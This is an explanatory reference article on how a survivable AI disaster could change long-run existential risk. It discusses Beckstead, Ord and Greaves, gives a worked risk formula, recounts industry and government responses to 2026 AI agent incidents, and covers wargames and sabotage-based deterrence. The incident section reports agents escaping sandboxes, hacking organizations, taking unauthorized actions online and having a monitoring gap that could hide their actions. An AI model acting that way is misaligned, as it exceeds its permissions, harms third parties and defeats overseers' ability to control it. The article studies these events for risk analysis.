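# Recoverable AI Disasters and Long-Run Existential Risk

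## What a recoverable AI disaster is and how it could matter in the long run

A recoverable AI disaster is an event in which an AI system causes harm on a very large scale, but people stop the system and humanity keeps the ability to rebuild. For example, an engineered pathogen might kill hundreds of millions of people, or several continents might lose electricity and water. No AI system has yet caused harm on that scale. The deaths alone would be reason enough to prevent such a disaster, but it may also make humanity more likely to lose its long-run future altogether, years or centuries later.

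People who study the question disagree even about whether a recoverable AI disaster would raise or lower long-run existential risk. Survivors might be poorer, more frightened and worse governed when they next had to handle a dangerous technology. They might also handle it with more care, having seen the damage such technology can do.

The definition requires that people have stopped the AI. If it were still at large, it could keep attacking, and nobody would know whether recovery was possible. But stopping one system does not erase the knowledge of how to build another, and much of the long-run worry comes from this.

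### Existential catastrophe, collapse and recovery

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He distinguishes three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form that nobody can change.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002, divides existential risks into four classes. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the point at which it has developed every important technology it could. This class includes a collapse without recovery. The third is flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity but in a way that wastes most of the future's potential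 value, as under a permanent world dictatorship. The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently ruins them.

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez defines civilizational collapse as nearly all the world's government, food, water and power systems failing at once for more than six months. Recovery means regaining roughly today's level of technology. This is a modest standard, since a society could meet it and still face every danger of the coming century. A collapse is unrecoverable if people survive for a time but never regain advanced technology. A setback is a smaller loss of technological progress, measured by the years needed to regain it. Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that nobody can change any longer.

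Whether a survivable disaster counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on whether it is judged before or after its long-run outcome is known. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under that definition, nobody can be sure at the time whether a disaster qualifies. If a disaster seemed recoverable but the survivors never rebuilt, it would turn out to have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves also considers a definition based on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which allows a judgement at the time. Calling a disaster "recoverable" is also a judgement about probabilities, which later events could overturn.

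The damage can also come long before anyone notices it. In a passage on climate change quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, *The Precipice* argues that if actions in this century all but lock in a disaster for a later one, this century could still be the time of the existential catastrophe. An AI disaster that put an unremovable regime in power would be similar, even if life looked tolerable for the first few decades.

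### From extinction alone to indirect effects

An older view among people who give great moral weight to the far future held that extinction matters far more than any lesser catastrophe. Humanity could last for many millions of years. If the survivors of a lesser catastrophe would always rebuild eventually, humanity would lose a few centuries of that time, rather than all of it as in extinction.

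Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, accepted the moral premise but disputed the factual one. The essay first ran on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and explained why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making body that grew out of GiveWell, worked on catastrophes that would leave survivors. For almost every danger, an event that kills hundreds of millions of people is much more probable than one that kills everybody. If there is some real chance that civilization would not fully recover from the smaller event, the probability of that event multiplied by the chance of not recovering may be about as large as the risk of outright extinction. In a hypothetical example, if the smaller event is fifty times as likely as extinction, a 2% chance of never recovering makes the two equally important.

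Beckstead thought recovery significantly more likely than not, but there is room for doubt because so little is known. The scientific, economic and social progress of the last few centuries has no parallel, and scholars disagree about what caused it. The historian David Christian told Beckstead that industrialization in some very general form was essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought it needed an unusual scientific culture, which arose in Europe and might not have arisen at all. Past disasters also provide little evidence, because only one on Beckstead's list, the Black Death, seems to have killed more than 5% of the world's population, and it struck before modern progress began.

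This is a good argument against being certain of recovery, but a weaker one for any particular probability of failure, because progress could be very robust even if we don't know what drives it.

Beckstead also made an exception for AI. With most dangers, the survivable version is clearly more likely, but an extremely powerful AI with the wrong goals might kill everyone about as easily as it could kill many people. The essay quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that people in stocked bunkers could outlast a nuclear war or a supervolcano, whereas a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, could seek out the survivors who threatened its goals. So the multiplication does not apply to AI without further argument, though the other half of Beckstead's case, about what happens after humanity survives a catastrophe,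 still does.

Ord later described such indirect effects in terms of existential risk factors, which raise the probability of existential catastrophe without being one themselves. He borrowed the idea from public health, where researchers count deaths by disease but also ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. Similarly, a factor's contribution to existential risk is the current total risk minus the risk that would remain without that factor. Ord's main example is war between great powers, to which he attributes perhaps a tenth of this century's existential risk. War can also lead to other disasters. Colin Rust, commenting on Beckstead's essay, pointed out that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the influenza pandemic of 1918 and the Second World War.

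### Three ways to lose by a disaster that humanity survives

There is some probability, *u*, that humanity would never recover. This includes the case in which survivors live on indefinitely without advanced technology and the case in which something else kills them while they are weak. Beckstead describes how this could happen even if some cities survived. Innovative science depends on a fairly small number of people and places, and on skills that teachers pass to students in person. A disaster that hit those places hardest could stall science for decades or longer. During that time, people would still have their existing weapons and might use up the remaining fossil fuels before finding substitutes.

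Humanity might instead recover and then face worse odds in developing advanced AI. Let *p₁* be the probability that developing advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe without a prior disaster, and *p₂* the same probability after one. Such catastrophes include an AI taking power for itself and a government using AI to make its own rule permanent. Beckstead thought the risk of a superintelligence with the wrong values would be significantly higher if less capable and less thoughtful scientists built it in a violent world under an authoritarian regime. Even a disaster that destroyed no technology could raise *p₂* by changing who runs the laboratories and how hurried they are. If a collapse does force humanity to start again, the comparison is between two separate transitions to advanced AI, which is how William MacAskill has modelled it.

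An interviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books summarized Ord's distinction between state risks, which humanity should deal with as fast as possible, and transition risks, which it should manage as sustainably as possible. Nuclear arsenals are a natural example of a state risk, because the danger adds up for as long as they exist. The development of advanced AI poses a transition risk. A disaster that delays AI by thirty years gives people more time to prepare for the transition, but it also leaves them exposed to other risks during those years.

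After a recoverable disaster, humanity might avoid existential catastrophe but still end up with a worse world than it would otherwise have had. Beckstead calls this a negative trajectory change. Openness, toleration and equality may depend on conditions that a great disaster would upset, and if global culture is becoming more uniform, one bad set of values could spread everywhere. In the extreme case, those values would be locked in, which counts as an existential catastrophe. In a milder case, civilization would spread, prosper and last, but treat some of its members, or its animals, noticeably worse than it might have.

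### Adding up the risk

Suppose the disaster comes before anyone has built superintelligence, so that the development of advanced AI still lies ahead. Without the disaster, the risk is p₁. With it, there is a probability *u* that humanity never recovers, and a probability 1 − *u* that it does recover and then runs the risk p₂. The total is

u + (1 − u)p₂

and the change that the disaster makes is

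u + (1 − u)p₂ − p₁.

The formula and the numbers below are this reference's own illustrations, not published estimates. Suppose u is 1% and p₁ is 10%. If the disaster makes later AI development more dangerous, so that p₂ is 15%, total risk rises from 10% to 15.85%. If it makes people careful enough that p₂ is only 8%, total risk falls to 8.92%, even including the 1% chance of never recovering.

The change can also be written as u(1 − p₂) + (p₂ − p₁), which separates the two sources of harm. In the bad case, failure to recover accounts for 0.85 percentage points of the increase and the more dangerous second attempt for 5. The effect on the second attempt dominates because u is small. With a larger u the balance shifts:

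| Chance of never recovering (u) | Total risk if p₂ = 15% | Total risk if p₂ = 8% | Value of p₂ at which total risk stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.09% | 8.09% | 9.91% |
| 1% | 15.85% | 8.92% | 9.09% |
| 5% | 19.25% | 12.60% | 5.26% |

If a disaster leaves civilization standing, u is close to zero, and even a slight gain in caution would lower the total risk. After a collapse with a 5% chance of no recovery, caution would have to cut the danger of the second attempt nearly in half just to keep the total from rising. If u is as large as p₁, no amount of learning can lower the total.

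None of these cases is close to being an existential catastrophe in itself. On the expected-value definition that Greaves discusses, the event would have to remove a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and she suggests 90% or 50% as a reasonable threshold. If a future without existential catastrophe is worth 1 and a future with one is worth 0, a rise in risk from 10% to 15.85% lowers expected value from 0.90 to 0.8415. This 6.5% loss is well below either threshold, but an event that caused it would still be a very serious risk factor.

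The formula accounts for the risk of existential catastrophe but not for how good the surviving futures are. Suppose that in the hopeful case, where risk falls to 8.92%, the disaster also worsens people's values, so that a future without catastrophe is worth 0.97 instead of 1. Expected value is then 0.9108 × 0.97, or about 0.883, which is lower than the original 0.90. A 1.2% loss of quality would be enough to cancel the whole gain in safety.

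It is easy to misestimate p₂. A world in which AI has caused a disaster is probably one in which AI is hard to control, so anyone who heard the news should become more pessimistic, even if the disaster itself had made nothing worse. Greaves meets the same problem with an imaginary dictatorship that AI has secretly made permanent. When the population finds out, its expectations plummet, but the takeover had already done the damage. Her preferred solution is to count only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. By that standard, p₁ and p₂ have to describe the same world with and without the disaster, keeping the technology and the underlying difficulty of controlling it the same. Comparing worlds that have had AI disasters with worlds where AI is easier to control would make disasters look more harmful than they are.

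### Warning shots

p₂ could be lower than p₁ mainly because a disaster might serve as a warning shot, a harmful event that leads people to take a larger danger more seriously. Until a disaster happens, the case for caution about advanced AI rests largely on arguments and small incidents. Once there are victims, governments might fund safety research or ban some kinds of AI system on a scale they had previously been unwilling to accept.

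Beckstead considered this and was not convinced, mainly because people learn narrow lessons. People often cite the 1918 influenza pandemic when arguing for better biosecurity, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. Soeren Mindermann replied in a comment that influenza had not been a problem of global coordination, and that a catastrophe caused by a failure to coordinate might teach societies to coordinate better in general. Beckstead doubted it because coordination failures have helped cause many devastating wars, and those wars do not seem to have made it easier to agree on climate change.

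The objection is much weaker when both the disaster and the later danger come from AI, just as a pandemic does teach people about pandemics. But AI poses many different dangers, so the lesson could still be too narrow. If terrorists used an AI model to design a pathogen, the natural response would be to control who may use such models, which does little about a system that pursues its own goals. A government might even conclude from the disaster that it must hurry to get the most powerful AI before its enemies do.

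A setback might also help by giving people more time to prepare, if it slowed industry more than it slowed science and social progress. Beckstead answered that preparing for a technology decades ahead is very hard and that much of the work becomes easier as the technology gets closer, whereas the quality of the people and institutions in charge matters whenever it arrives. Mindermann replied that people and institutions could improve during the extra time. That is possible, but a disaster large enough to delay AI by decades would probably damage them too, and Beckstead saw no reason to expect it to slow technology more than social progress.

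Beckstead judged that the harmful effects outweigh the helpful ones overall, though he admitted he would find this hard to justify formally. He was writing about events that kill hundreds of millions of people, so he could fairly call a warning shot at that scale an extremely harmful way to become better prepared. The hopeful view is most plausible for a much smaller AI disaster, which would do far less harm and might provide nearly the same warning.

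## The AI agent incidents of 2026: what companies and governments did next

The AI incidents of 2026 are a small real-world test of how people respond when AI causes harm. In July, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, using software much as a person would.) Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, soon disclosed that its agents had hacked three organizations. Meta then disclosed one break-in and Google three, according to a dated list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

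These incidents posed no threat to civilization, so the chance of never recovering, *u*, was zero. They could change long-run risk only through p₂, by making the later development of advanced AI safer or more dangerous. By early December the evidence was mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their work more than once, but Google kept releasing new models, and the US government favored voluntary commitments over limits.

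### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had stopped some training of its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on models it was preparing for deployment and, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

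Anthropic also temporarily halted reinforcement learning after agents in testing environments took unauthorized action on the internet, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) adds that the company paused some evaluations. Anthropic's post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a pause of several weeks that covered only the riskier training environments.

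Both companies then began to ask for a slower AI race. OpenAI did so on 9 September, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday.

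OpenAI paused again on 20 September, suspending training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had restarted its largest training run only 23 days earlier. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* notes that the second pause also covered evaluations. It extended to the company's internal use of the models as well, and lasted 11 days, until 1 October.

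During those 11 days OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI made the decision on 28 September because its own researchers had safety concerns. This was a sacrifice for a company that sells access to its models. But the break-ins had all happened during companies' own tests and research, and a model can cause that kind of harm before anyone releases it.

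In late October, OpenAI explained what it had changed before resuming training. It had barred internet access and set teams of its own agents to try to escape their restricted environments. Some succeeded. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. The company then patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, so the exercise also made other people's systems safer.

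OpenAI said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, but this did not rule out harder ways. On 22 October two outside safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several further vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organizations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

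Anthropic announced the longest delay on 30 November. It had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. The company was training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

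Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he currently calls Anthropic's own measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company could drop them.

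### Did the incidents make developers more careful?

| Company and work stopped | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | A model had escaped its sandbox |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning and some evaluations, late summer | Several weeks | Agents had acted without authorization |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models, from 20 September | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
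| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model, from November | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The incidents clearly caused some caution. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's first one followed directly from what their own agents had done, and it is hard to believe that the companies would have stopped then otherwise. Each pause also delayed the company's work in a market where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay.

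It is less clear that the caution made later AI development much safer. OpenAI's first pause did not prevent a second escape about three weeks after the largest run restarted. The September repairs were more thorough but mostly concerned containment. Better sandboxes and monitoring make today's agents less likely to escape, but they do much less to ensure that a far more capable system has acceptable goals. Anthropic's figure of 18,000 vulnerabilities is also hard to interpret, since it shows a great deal of work but not how many problems remain.

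Beckstead had expected people to draw narrow lessons from a catastrophe, and the repairs fit that expectation. But by November Amodei was calling for outside audits, limits on self-improving AI and rules that would tie progress in capabilities to progress in safety. These proposals address more than agents breaking into websites, which is some evidence that people can learn a broad lesson about AI from a narrow failure, at least when they already believed much of it.

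However, the incidents may not have been the main reason. Amodei gave two reasons for his September essay, the first being that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He also insisted that no security incident had prompted the November delay. Anthropic might have slowed down anyway as its models became more powerful. This illustrates the problem Greaves raises of separating what an event causes from what it reveals. The break-ins did some damage, but they also showed how capable the agents had become, and that capability would have given companies some reason to worry even if every agent had stayed inside its test.

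Promises of caution can also weaken once companies have to carry them out. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with employee-like access, and OpenAI followed. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the commitment but wrote that neither company had given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because companies have intellectual property to protect. He also doubted that a law could require risk reports that would be hard for a determined company to game. On this view, the change in attitude is real, but much of its effect depends on people who have strong reasons to limit outsiders' access.

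### Competitors that kept going

Google offers the clearest evidence that companies kept racing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is unsympathetic to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wanted to slow.

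Companies train models well before they release them, so these dates do not prove that Google's research went on at full speed. Google may also have tightened its security without stopping work. But most people would not expect four frontier models in about five weeks after the industry had endorsed a slower pace. There is also no clear example of a company stopping its training because of a rival's accident. Anthropic's first pause came after OpenAI's, but Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with.

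A company that holds back alone gives its competitors time to catch up. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it asked for common standards so that companies that take longer to test their systems would not fall behind. Amodei also argued that voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. These appeals may be self-interested, but they fit what happened in the autumn, when OpenAI was willing to stop for days or weeks and resumed work once it thought it had fixed the immediate problem.

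Rivalry between countries also limited caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, the United States could delay several times by six weeks without losing its lead, but it could not delay indefinitely.

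Thezvi replied that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that China does not join. He wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If rivalry is the main obstacle, a larger disaster could remove it by frightening all sides into an agreement. But if Amodei would refuse even that pause, because he thinks AI's benefits are too great and that careful companies can build it safely, a disaster would have to change his mind about the technology itself.

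Amodei also wanted to widen the American lead. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, he supported three bills to tighten controls on exports of AI chips and related technology, and lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but it could also convince China that it must hurry.

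### More government oversight, but few new limits

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that President Trump refused to slow AI down, saying the technology was vital to the national interest. But in a recent poll it cites, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

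On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks little beyond embarrassment.

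The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer, and news of it came out one day after the signing (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long, and the FTC also planned to make senior executives testify, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

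The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be liable when the cybersecurity tests they run lead to hacks. Such liability would give every company a financial reason to test its agents more carefully, whether or not its rivals did the same. But the FTC's authority concerns unfair or deceptive practices, so it is an awkward basis for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train.

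On 4 October, Trump also chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due at the start of February 2027 if the count runs from 4 October. Its members include the vice president and the defence secretary, and its report must cover the dangers of both AI and excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

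Clayton spoke about both oversight and competition. After the first meeting in mid-October, he said in an interview that the group had agreed on how to implement the accord (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). In the same interview, he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors and said, "We need to stay ahead of them" (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*).

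A day later Clayton said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". He was considering a legal duty for companies to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited a case in which Anthropic agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The government had told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. Mandatory reporting would be useful even if it slowed nobody down, because officials can't learn from failures they don't know about.

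Democrats in Congress wanted more than a task force. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority. According to The Business Times, large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections made safety legislation more likely. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Diario TI notes that he left the specific thresholds to a qualified agency.

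Such a law would greatly expand state control over AI, and the people who hold that power could also misuse it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also thought that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out. The proposal exempts smaller companies, which weakens this second complaint, though a newcomer that caught up with the leaders would face the full cost. His first complaint is more serious, especially because governments may keep emergency powers after the danger has passed.

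But the federal government has gained little direct control so far. By the end of November, its response to the incidents consisted mainly of an investigation under existing law, a voluntary agreement and a task force that had not yet reported. These steps are too limited to justify a strong fear of authoritarian rule, or much confidence that companies will have to be careful.

The United States and China also took a modest step towards cooperation. On 25 September, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to share information about AI incidents, along with a dialogue on AI (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. It might stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other, provided that both are willing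 to admit their failures quickly, but it does not slow AI development.

### What a larger disaster would change

The harm in 2026 was small, and no one reported any deaths. The incidents included break-ins, attempts to get into government websites and a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* attributes to one of Anthropic's models. A disaster with many victims would put far more pressure on governments, and they might respond with strict safety rules, a military programme of their own, or both. The mild response in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how strongly governments would respond to a disaster.

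The companies also kept their staff, records and computers, so they could investigate what had happened and resume work within weeks. People who had to restart AI development after a long interruption might have none of these.

These incidents were easier to attribute than a disaster might be. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI publicly took responsibility for it. Google took about four months to disclose its three break-ins, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Anthropic's agents submitted their visa applications between May and August, but the case became public only in the autumn. When agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research group Transluce noticed tactics similar to those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. If a deadly attack left evidence no better than that, a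 government would have to decide whether to blame an AI company or a foreign enemy.

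## An AI attack mistaken for an enemy's: war and arms racing

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour game that the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, ran four times in 2025 with a group of officials and analysts. In the game, a cyberattack kills Americans and nobody knows who is behind it. A government that blamed the wrong party could start a war, and stopping the AI would not by itself end the war.

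### The RAND exercise

Fifty people took part, playing the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts.

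In the first half, the players heard that a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents that nobody controlled were responsible. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

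The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents could spread. These responses conflicted, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

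Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centers and better protecting military communications. But the players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses. They also wanted ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis. A Chinese government that was also under attack could easily see American deterrence as preparation for war.

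Once the players knew that an AI was responsible, every group said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wished the US and China had set up a back channel beforehand. The US-China incident channel of 2026 could become roughly that. They disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying potentially dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

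The exercise is good evidence that attribution matters, but weak evidence about how likely a war would be. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players wanted to strike China, and nobody played the Chinese government. The players also got the right answer after a week, whereas real officials might wait much longer or never be sure.

### How a mistake could lead to war

Officials would have some reason to suspect a state. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, mainly because human experts are scarce, and that AI will ease this shortage. Until recently, officials could have inferred that a government was behind an attack that disabled much of a country, since hardly anyone else had enough experts. Capable AI agents make that inference unreliable, but officials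 may keep making it out of habit.

A rogue AI's attack could also look exactly like the use of a weapon that states already fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several "superweapons" that AI might give a state, including a cyberweapon that can suddenly destroy a rival's critical infrastructure.

Tracing the agents to a Chinese laboratory would not show whether the attack was deliberate, because the laboratory might have lost control of them by accident. RAND's players wanted a way to tell accidents from deliberate attacks. The same question could arise with a disease. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran ten exercises in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus leads to a pandemic (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 2026).

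Leaders might not feel able to wait for an investigation. If the attack was spreading through military networks, they could fear that their orders would not get through the next day and feel they had to retaliate while they still could. Nuclear weapons make this much more dangerous. Stephen Clare notes in 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* that a country can retaliate with nuclear weapons so quickly that there may be no time to explain a mistake.

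People are also more likely to see an accident as hostile when they already expect an attack. On 27 October 1962, near the peak of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 spy plane lost its way near the North Pole and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it. The pilot turned back in time, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked President Kennedy in a letter whether the flight was a provocation. An AI attack on vehicles, drones and power systems could produce many such incidents at once.

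A third motive for war is the fear that a rival will soon be too strong to resist. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "strategic monopoly" for a lead in AI so large that one state could dominate all others, including those with nuclear weapons. A state that expects a rival to gain such a lead may prefer to attack first. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, which shows that governments can feel this temptation and still resist it.

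A disaster could strengthen the temptation by changing who is ahead. Suppose it destroyed many American data centers but left most Chinese ones working. Clare describes a similar commitment problem at the core of US-China relations, where a deal that seems fair today may not stay acceptable to both countries if one grows faster than the other. Economic growth shifts power over decades, but losing data centers could shift it in a few days. American leaders might then think they would never again be in as good a position to fight.

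### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of a rival's lead can also keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War. Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain a strategic monopoly must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project, and might then use hackers or insiders to secretly corrupt the AI's training. If this failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply. The next steps would be missile strikes on the data center and, in the worst case, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is so much easier than defense that the superpowers are already in this position. An underground data center, for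 example, could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

If MAIM worked, it would reduce racing as well as the risk of one country's domination, because nobody gains much by rushing to build something that rivals will disable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts part of this case, arguing that mutual deterrence slows both sides down and deserves particular attention if there is substantive evidence that an AI catastrophe is imminent. A large but recoverable AI disaster could well provide such evidence.

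But *Against racing to AGI* also objects that deterrence could lead to military escalation and would probably only delay advanced AI. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The response to the incidents of 2026 may have brought this situation closer. When Anthropic moved sensitive training to isolated computers and fixed thousands of vulnerabilities, it protected its systems from thieves and runaway agents, but presumably also made them harder for a foreign government to sabotage quietly.

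MAIM also depends on governments knowing who or what caused an incident. If a rogue AI shut down the power station next to a Chinese data center, China could reasonably take this for American sabotage. Even an ordinary software fault might look suspicious because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack. They want governments to agree on the steps of escalation in advance, allow inspections and build data centers far from cities. Those are good ideas, but officials can use an agreed list of steps to interpret an attack only once they know who carried it out. MAIM would therefore be least reliable right after an AI attack, which may be when it is needed most.

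Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the United States take measures to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than focus on winning the race or try to restrict the pace of progress. Faster attribution of attacks and a tested communication line to Beijing would serve that aim, and both would be useful whether or not MAIM works.

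### Why racing makes AI more dangerous

Even if nobody goes to war, a disaster could raise p₂, the risk in later AI development, by making countries hurry to build AI. Some players in every run of the RAND exercise argued that the United States would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and wanted plans for developing it rapidly. Their reaction is understandable, but it would mean rushing to build powerful AI just after AI had proved dangerous.

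*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects safety. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

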